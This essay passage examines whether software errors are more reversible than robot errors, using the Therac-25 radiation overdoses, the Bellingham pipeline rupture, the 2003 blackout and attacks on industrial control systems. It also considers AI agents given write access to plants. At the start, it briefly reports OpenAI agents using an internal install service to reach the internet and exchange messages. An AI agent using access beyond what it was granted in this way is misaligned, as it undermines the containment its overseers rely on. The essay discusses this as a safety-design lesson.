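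Several barriers are safer than one only if they don't share a weakness. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, independently, both fail once in 10,000. If the same flaw causes both to fail, both fail once in 100. OpenAI had let its agents use one internal service to install software, and the agents also used it to reach the internet and exchange messages. OpenAI says it is now building its controls so that compromising a single service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

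A more accurate fourth premise would be that an agent's reach has limits, but people can badly misjudge where those limits are.

### One robot against one networked agent

Comparing a lone robot with an internet-connected agent may be unfair, because robots can be connected too. One faulty update to ten thousand delivery vehicles could injure ten thousand people, even if each vehicle hits only one person.

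The comparison between agents and robots depends on what counts as one machine. If each running copy counts separately, the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, and we should divide the harm among them before comparing it with the harm from one robot arm. If all the machines that share a fault count as one, those agents might be a single system, but so would the ten thousand vehicles. Comparing all 700 agents with one arm applies a different rule to each side and exaggerates how much more widely an agent can do harm.

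Software is much easier to copy than a robot. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its experiments. Someone would have to build that many robots, and the robots could injure people only where people are. So, at least for now, one instruction is more likely to set off hundreds of agents than hundreds of robots. That doesn't make the agents' errors worse, since most leaked files can't kill anyone, unlike a fleet of vehicles.

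Networked robots also make software errors and robot errors harder to separate. Anthropic is offering a first group of laboratories and manufacturers a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for agents that operate physical devices. If an agent has credentials for a hundred laboratory machines and sends them all the same wrong temperature, the error spreads as easily as other software errors, but it ruins physical samples. A thermal cutoff in each machine could still prevent the damage, unless the agent's credentials also let it change the cutoff.

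## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, relied on software for several jobs that interlocks had done in an earlier model. Interlocks are devices, such as thermal cutoffs, that keep a machine from doing something dangerous whatever its software commands. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six known patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The case is hard to classify as either a software error or a robot error because mistakes in a program led to permanent injuries.

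### One beam, two treatments

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For tumors near the skin, it aimed the electrons at the patient while magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumors, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evened out. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as the electron mode's.

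The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to bring the right parts into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror, which staff used with an ordinary light to see where the beam would land. The beam was supposed to stay off in this position.

The main danger was that the machine would fire a beam at X-ray strength while the turntable was in either of the other two positions. With no target or flattener in the way, the full electron beam would hit a small area of the patient.

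AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. Its earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that checked the machine's setup. AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and had software make the checks instead. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, partly from code for older machines. When AECL analyzed the machine's safety in 1983, it left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

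### Six overdoses

The doses below are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it, but the Therac-25 irradiated small areas, so the damage depended on the tissue in those areas.

| Date and place | Intended dose | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Not reported | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | She lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
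| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Not reported | 13,000 to 17,000 | She died of cancer in November, but would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Not reported | No figure, but probably much less than in the 1987 accident | Surgery and skin grafts left her with minor disability and scarring |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | He became largely paralyzed and died of the overdose five months later |
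| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Not reported | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | He died of the overdose three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | He died in April of complications related to the overdose, but already had terminal cancer |

All of these estimates are rough. When clinics later simulated the faults, they measured very different doses on different machines.

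At first, the people treating the patients did not recognize the injuries as overdoses. The woman in Marietta told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. About two weeks later, the hospital's physicist saw reddening on her back that matched the burn on her front, as if the burn had gone right through her.

The first Yakima patient developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad, so they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They recorded the cause as unknown. They did not go back to her case until the second Yakima patient developed similar stripes more than a year later, when they found that the first patient had a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under the skin.

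### The Tyler fault

The same operator was at the console for both accidents in Tyler. Each time, she typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e". She was experienced enough to make the correction quickly. The screen showed the corrected prescription, but the machine was still using part of the old one.

The program ran several tasks side by side, and these tasks shared information by reading and changing the same stored values. The error developed in six steps:

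1. The operator typed "x", filled in the rest and reached the last line of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished entering data.
2. One task looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator moved back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the last line within those eight seconds.
4. Another task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
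5. The first task should have noticed the change too. It paused several times while setting the magnets, and could check for edits during each pause. But it made this check only if a marker was on, and it turned the marker off at the end of the first pause. It therefore missed any edit after that.
6. Once the magnets were ready, the program checked whether the operator had finished entering data. The record from the first step still showed that she had, so the program moved on without looking up the settings for electrons.

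When the operator turned the beam on, the machine used the X-ray beam settings while the turntable was in the position for electrons. The program did not check for this mismatch.

After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. He and the operator repeated what she had typed until they got the same error message, and found that it depended on how fast they edited the prescription. Hager needed practice before he could produce the error at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type quickly. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident, so ordinary use was evidently unlikely to reveal the fault.

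The operator's mistake was easy to undo, and she corrected it fully on the screen. But the mode had already taken effect in more than one place, and her correction reached only some of them. As with the deleted table in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the part someone would naturally check looked right.

### The Yakima fault

In the second Yakima accident, the operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave a "set" command to return it to the treatment position, but the beam came on with the mirror still in its path.

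The cause was a different fault. During setup, the program repeatedly ran a test routine, and each pass added 1 to a counter. The program checked the position of the turntable only if the counter wasn't zero. The counter occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero and the program skipped the check.

| Pass | Counter | Did the program check the position? |
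|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 255 | 255 | Yes |
| 256 | 0 | No |
| 257 | 1 | Yes |
| 512 | 0 | No |

The routine ran several hundred times during setup. In 600 passes, for example, the program would skip the check twice. Leveson and Turner report that the overdose occurred because the operator gave the "set" command at the moment the counter returned to zero.

The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If it made one pass each time, the counter returned to zero every 25.6 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. A command given at a random moment would then have a 1 in 256 chance of arriving while the counter was at zero. The real chance of an overdose was probably much lower, since clinics used these machines for years with only one or two known accidents of this kind (the Hamilton overdose may have been the second). Presumably an overdose also required some other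 condition.

AECL's correction was simple. Instead of adding 1 on each pass, the program now stored the same nonzero number every time.

### Why the overdoses continued

The console gave operators very little warning. When the first Tyler patient received his overdose, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The dose display was also misleading. It showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, because the beam was too intense for the instruments measuring it.

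The machine classified the problem as minor and only paused. An operator could continue just by pressing the "P" key, for "proceed". Operators were used to doing this because the machine often stopped for reasons that had never hurt anyone. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. The Tyler operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

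The operator pressed "P" just as the patient was getting up from the table to find help, and the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. In Hamilton, the machine paused five times and displayed "no dose" each time, and the operator there pressed "P" after each of the first four pauses.

AECL also kept telling clinics that the machine could not have caused the injuries. Its engineers told the physicist in Marietta that the beam could not come on without spreading properly. After the Hamilton accident, they suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although they could not reproduce the failure. They changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Partly because of this claim, the staff in Yakima concluded that the machine had not burned their first patient. In February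 1986 AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the burn, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere.

A month later, after the first Tyler accident, AECL again said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second patient received his fatal dose four days later.

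Other people had already proposed better safeguards. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not announce one until after the last accident. In November 1985 the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that nobody could continue by pressing "P". AECL only reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

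After the second Tyler accident, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. AECL spent months negotiating a fuller set of corrections with the FDA. An AECL manager later said that these would have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them.

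In February 1987, 20 months after the first accident, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final plan that July included hardware to cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, even if the software failed.

### Which side does the error belong to?

Classified by cause, the overdoses look like software errors. AECL could correct both faults with small changes to the program, but those changes could not heal the injured patients. The case therefore contradicts the simple claim that software errors, unlike a robot's, can be undone.

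The Therac-25 case gives little support to the opposing argument, however. That argument concerns software agents, and the Therac-25's program was not an AI system. More importantly, the injuries were permanent because radiation had destroyed living tissue, the kind of harm that defenders of the usual contrast have in mind. They could also reasonably cite the machine as evidence for their side. Although it harmed people with radiation instead of force, it resembled a robot much more than an assistant with access to a mailbox, because it sensed the position of its own parts, moved them and acted on a person's body under software control.

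Sorting errors by cause would also leave few robot errors to compare. Suppose a factory robot's arm hits a technician because of a wrong number in its program. If that is a software error, so is nearly every mistake in a robot's planning or control, and only failures such as a snapped cable would count as robot errors. It makes more sense to sort errors by their effects, as with the robot that emails a bedroom photograph. The overdoses then belong with robots' physical errors.

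The Therac-20 is a more serious challenge to drawing the line at software. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it, then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused this, and that the Therac-20 contained the same programming fault that had killed patients on the Therac-25 in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

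Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety depends on the system around it. How easily a software fault can be undone also depends on that system, including what the program controls and what might stop it. A damaged body is harder to restore than a damaged file, but software errors can damage bodies too, so we can't assume an error can be undone just because it began in software.

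Even "software error" is an incomplete description. Leveson and Turner consider it nearly useless to name software as the cause of such accidents, since the only remedies would then be to write perfect software, which nobody can do, or to use no software at all. They also blame the missing interlocks, AECL's failure to follow up on reports and its unrealistic estimates of risk. Leaving out an interlock is a hardware decision, so classifying the overdoses by cause would not make them entirely software failures either.

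If a software agent operated a machine like this, its errors would also be physical errors. An agent that corrected "x" to "e" could easily do it within eight seconds every time, so it might trigger the Tyler fault far more often than people did. The resulting overdoses would support the worst-case claim more strongly than any leaked address, but only because the agent controlled a dangerous machine.

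Each Therac-25 overdose injured one person, because the machine treated one patient at a time in a shielded room. AECL had installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada, and there were only six known victims in the 19 months between the first and last accidents. After the overdose in Hamilton, staff treated six more patients on the same machine that day without incident. Most of the machine's malfunctions were trivial, since an operator could usually deal with them by pressing a key. The case therefore fits the premise that a machine's reach limits the harm it can do, at least for a machine in one room. However, a program that runs an industrial plant can endanger many people at once.

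## Software errors in industrial control systems

An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that runs a physical plant, such as a pipeline, a power grid or a factory. The Therac-25 could harm only the patient in its treatment room, but one control system can run hundreds of miles of pipe or wire. Although its software has no body, an error in it can kill people far from the computer.

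### From the screen to the valve

*Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how most large pipelines for liquids work. When an operator in a control room clicks to start a pump, the main computer sends a message, often over a telephone line, to a small controller at the pumping station. The controller turns the message into an electrical signal that starts the motor. Measurements travel the other way, from sensors through the local controller to the main computer, which updates the operator's screen and sounds an alarm if a reading crosses a limit. On a power grid, the device being controlled is often a breaker, a switch that can interrupt the current in a high-voltage line.

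A program in this chain can do harm by failing to deliver a correct command or by showing the operator a screen that no longer matches the state of the plant, even if it never sends a wrong command.

A robot arm can hit only as hard as its motors allow, but a software command that takes almost no energy to send can operate a valve controlling energy the plant already holds. In the Bellingham accident, about 39 miles of 16-inch pipe lay upstream of one valve, enough to hold roughly 5,600 tonnes of gasoline. Even at one meter per second, that much liquid has about 2.8 million joules of kinetic energy, some 14 times as much as a two-tonne car at 50 kilometers per hour. If the valve closes, the liquid behind it slows down and its pressure rises. Burning a single liter of the gasoline releases over ten times the kinetic energy of the whole column.

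Industrial plants have safeguards that work without the main computer. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a local controller can protect its station if it loses contact with the control room. These devices often determine whether a software error causes a minor problem or a disaster.

### The Bellingham pipeline rupture

On the afternoon of 10 June 1999, two controllers in Renton, Washington, were operating the Olympic Pipe Line Company's 400 miles of pipeline. A colleague in the computer room was adding two records to the control system's historical database to store measurements of pump vibration. He was a pipeline controller temporarily assigned as system administrator, and he had no formal training in the software. He added the records while the system was running the pipeline.

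| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 3:00 | The administrator adds the records. One of the controllers prepares to switch a delivery of gasoline to a different terminal |
| 3:10 | The computer begins to report database errors. The administrator rechecks his records, finds nothing wrong and leaves the room |
| 3:19 | Pressure rises after the switch. The controller tries to start a second pump, the normal remedy, but the system does not carry out the command |
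| About 3:25 | Pumps at a terminal called Bayview shut down, pressure there rises and an inlet valve starts to close |
| 3:28 | The pressure behind the valve reaches nearly 1,500 pounds per square inch, and the pipe bursts 23 miles upstream |
| About 3:45 | A supervisor deletes the new records, and the system soon recovers |
| 4:11 to 4:17 | With the supervisor's approval, the controller reopens the valve and restarts the pumps |
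| 4:34 | After a leak alert and a call from an employee who had smelled gasoline, valves close off the broken section |
| 5:02 | The gasoline catches fire |

About 237,000 gallons escaped into a creek that ran through a park. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns. An 18-year-old most likely lost consciousness in the fumes and drowned.

Olympic had a backup computer, but it copied every change from the main one, including the new records, just as a database replica repeats a mistaken deletion. The administrator switched to the backup a moment before the pipe burst, but it never worked properly.

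The supervisor undid the software change just by deleting two records, but the pipe had burst about 15 minutes earlier. The NTSB suggests that he might have restored the computers quickly if somebody had told him about the errors at 3:10, 18 minutes before the rupture.

Once the computers were working again, the staff restarted the pipeline without knowing it had ruptured. The readings that would have shown the rupture were on the backup computer, which had been off, and nobody had yet built a screen to display the pressure trend at Bayview. Olympic estimated that a third of the spilled gasoline escaped because of the restart.

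Deleting the records also destroyed evidence. Investigators later entered faulty records repeatedly but did not reproduce the slowdown. The NTSB concluded that the database work had likely caused it, because the trouble began soon after the administrator added the records and ended after the supervisor removed them, but the exact fault will probably never be known.

### How much of the rupture was due to software?

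The NTSB listed five probable causes, the last of which was the work on the live control system. Its findings about what would have happened otherwise help distinguish their roles.

| What went wrong | What NTSB concluded |
|---|---|
| A contractor's digging gouged the pipe in 1994, and Olympic's inspectors missed it | An undamaged pipe would probably have withstood the pressure |
| Olympic misjudged later inspection data and did not dig up the pipe | It would have found severe damage and repaired it |
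| Olympic did not test Bayview's safety devices under realistic conditions, and a relief valve did not work reliably | Correcting the relief valve might have prevented the surge |
| Bayview's inlet valve closed unexpectedly 41 times in six months, and Olympic did not find out why | An investigation would have uncovered the faulty relief valve |
| Staff changed the database on the live control system | With a responsive system, the controller could probably have prevented the surge |

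The pressure where the pipe broke was about 1,433 pounds per square inch, slightly below the permitted maximum, so the pipeline was already unsound before the database work. Earlier closures of the inlet valve had not burst it because the controllers had been able to keep the pressure down each time. On 10 June the slowdown prevented them from doing so, and the company's older mistakes contributed to a fatal rupture.

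The relief valve was a second safeguard that only seemed to work. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the pipeline regulator, the supplier had set it to open at far too low a pressure. A mechanic tried to correct this by replacing the spring, but the new one was identical. He then tightened it so far that the valve became unreliable, although it passed his tests. The letter also advises pipeline companies to test database changes first on a separate computer, or sandbox, where the administrator's two records could have done no harm.

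### The blackout of August 2003

In the blackout of 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no sign that their software had failed, unlike the controllers at Bellingham, who could see that their system was not responding to them. FirstEnergy used an alarm program to warn its operators when a line disconnected or a voltage left its normal range. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the program stalled while processing an alarm. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, but nothing alerted the operators to them or to the program's failure. Because they received no alarms, the operators assumed the grid was in good order.

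At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Engineers restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The engineers had not checked with the operators whether the alarms were working.

From 3:05 onward, three of FirstEnergy's main lines disconnected, mostly because they had touched overgrown trees. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines. Suppose three lines each carry 600 megawatts and have a limit of 1,000. If one disconnects, the other two carry 900 each. If a second disconnects, the last one must carry 1,800, so it disconnects as well. The real grid has far more lines, but it failed in a similar way.

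By 3:46 the only remedy left was to cut power to many customers around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that. Nobody did, and at 4:06 the loss of another overloaded line set off a cascade that spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was buried in a program of four million lines, and that an official US-Canadian inquiry mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the council that oversaw the grid's reliability, does not treat the alarm processor's failure as a cause. It traces the blackout to what people and organizations decided or neglected to do.

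That is a sensible way to decide who should fix what, but the software still mattered. With working alarms, the operators would have had about 40 minutes between the loss of the first main line and 3:46, though given their training, they might not have used that time well. The control room of the organization that coordinated the regional grid also had a gap in its monitoring. An analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of a monitoring program while he fixed a problem, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch.

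Engineers could restore the grid itself because most lines and power stations had disconnected automatically to avoid damage, though some areas waited four days for power. But *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths than expected in New York City during the blackout, an increase of 28 percent. Possible reasons include stopped elevators, closed pharmacies and slower ambulances.

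Such deaths are easy to miss because few are obviously due to a power failure. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates about 160 deaths beyond the seven that officials in Spain had confirmed. These are statistical estimates, and no one can say which of the New Yorkers would have lived if FirstEnergy's alarms had worked. But they suggest that restoring power does not fully reverse a blackout.

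### Deliberate attacks

Attackers have used software to damage or disrupt industrial systems. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. Reinstalling clean software would not have repaired a wrecked centrifuge, though its owner could replace it. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers on the Ukrainian grid and cut off power to many customers for several hours. Staff could reverse this physical change by closing the breakers, though customers had already gone hours without power.

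The most recent case is a series of attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, says they targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. It describes the attacks' aim as purely destructive and compares them to arson. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the attacks did not disrupt the generation or distribution of energy.

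The attack mostly damaged control equipment. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the wind and solar sites kept producing electricity, but the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended. The attackers had corrupted firmware, the built-in software that a device needs to run. This can permanently damage devices that don't verify their firmware. Even if the manufacturer has an intact copy, a device that no longer starts may be unable to load it.

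A second heat and power plant came under attack in the same month, as CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed the following August. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a controller that the attacker had worked through, which was so badly damaged that a laboratory could not recover any data from it. This doesn't quite prove that the controller was beyond repair, and a plant can normally buy another. Still, contrary to the expected pattern, the moving machines in the Polish attacks kept working, and the lasting damage was to small computers whose software somebody had changed.

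Attacks show what is physically possible, but they are very weak evidence of how often errors have the same result. An attacker looks for the most damaging action, gets around safeguards and chooses when to act. The Polish attacks came during freezing weather and snowstorms. An ordinary mistake isn't designed to cause damage, so it is more likely to be harmless or to be stopped by a working safeguard. It is also unlikely to affect 30 sites on one day unless they share a fault or a faulty update.

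A failure and an attack can be hard to tell apart at first. CERT Polska investigated the event at the second plant as a possible attack because it knew of similar events. It urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

### What AI agents can do in these systems

An AI agent could do more harm in an industrial plant if it has write access, which is permission to change settings or send commands. An agent with only read access can study sensor data and predict that a pump will fail, while one that also has write access can stop the pump.

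In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on AI in control systems and the equipment they run. The guidance accepts that AI can save money and improve decisions, but warns that models of a plant's processes may drift over time and that AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed. For example, a model trained on readings from a new pump could become less accurate as the pump wears down. Either problem can occur without the AI having write access to the control system, since an operator who trusts a bad prediction may send the wrong command.

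The guidance is a set of warnings, not a survey, and there seems to be no public count of plants that let an AI agent send commands, so it is unclear how common this is. There is clearly interest, since Anthropic shared a preview of a standard for agents that operate physical devices with manufacturers as well as laboratories. But testing an agent on laboratory instruments or factory machines is very different from putting one in charge of a pipeline.

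A count of agents with write access to valves and breakers would also miss errors like the one at Bellingham. The administrator's two records did not command any pump or valve, but they were on the same computer as the program that did. The NTSB found that all of Olympic's operators used one login, which had enough authority to take the computer's entire capacity away from running the pipeline. A company that forbids an agent to operate equipment but lets it maintain the database behind the control system might wrongly believe that the agent cannot affect the plant.

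Agents also already maintain databases, and a mistake like the PocketOS deletion would be far more dangerous in a database connected to a pipeline.

### Is only the physical part irreversible?

People who hold the usual view that software errors are easier to undo than a robot's can cite these incidents as evidence. The supervisor at Bellingham could repair the database by deleting two records, but no one could bring back the three people who died. FirstEnergy's engineers could restart a server as often as they liked. In both cases, the effects outside the computers could not be undone, even though those inside could.

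This description is largely right. If we classify errors by their effects, as with the Therac-25, the rupture counts as a physical error, so it is not evidence that a misdirected email is harder to undo than a crushed hand. The Polish controllers are the exception, but they are comparatively cheap to replace.

However, people also use the contrast between software and robots to decide how careful to be, which means inferring that an action can be undone because it is only software. That inference fails here. The administrator's change was about as easy to reverse as any change can be, and somebody did reverse it. Knowing beforehand that it was reversible would not have helped anyone predict the consequences, because they depended on a gouge in a pipe, a faulty relief valve and a delivery that happened to be in progress.

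A defender could reply that a pipeline's control system is not "only software", because it senses pressures and moves valves under software control. On a literal reading, Olympic's 400-mile pipeline was therefore a robot. That would preserve the contrast, but adding a record to a database would then count as working on a robot, and most people who maintain databases don't see their job that way. It would also weaken the opposing argument, because one robot could then black out a region of 50 million people, and the premise that a robot's reach limits its harm would be true only of much smaller machines.

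These systems' errors took time to become irreversible. The rupture at Bellingham came 18 minutes after the first error message, and the cascade in Ohio began nearly two hours after the last working alarm. For much of that time, people could still have corrected the software before it contributed to lasting harm, if they had known that something was wrong and what the computers were connected to.
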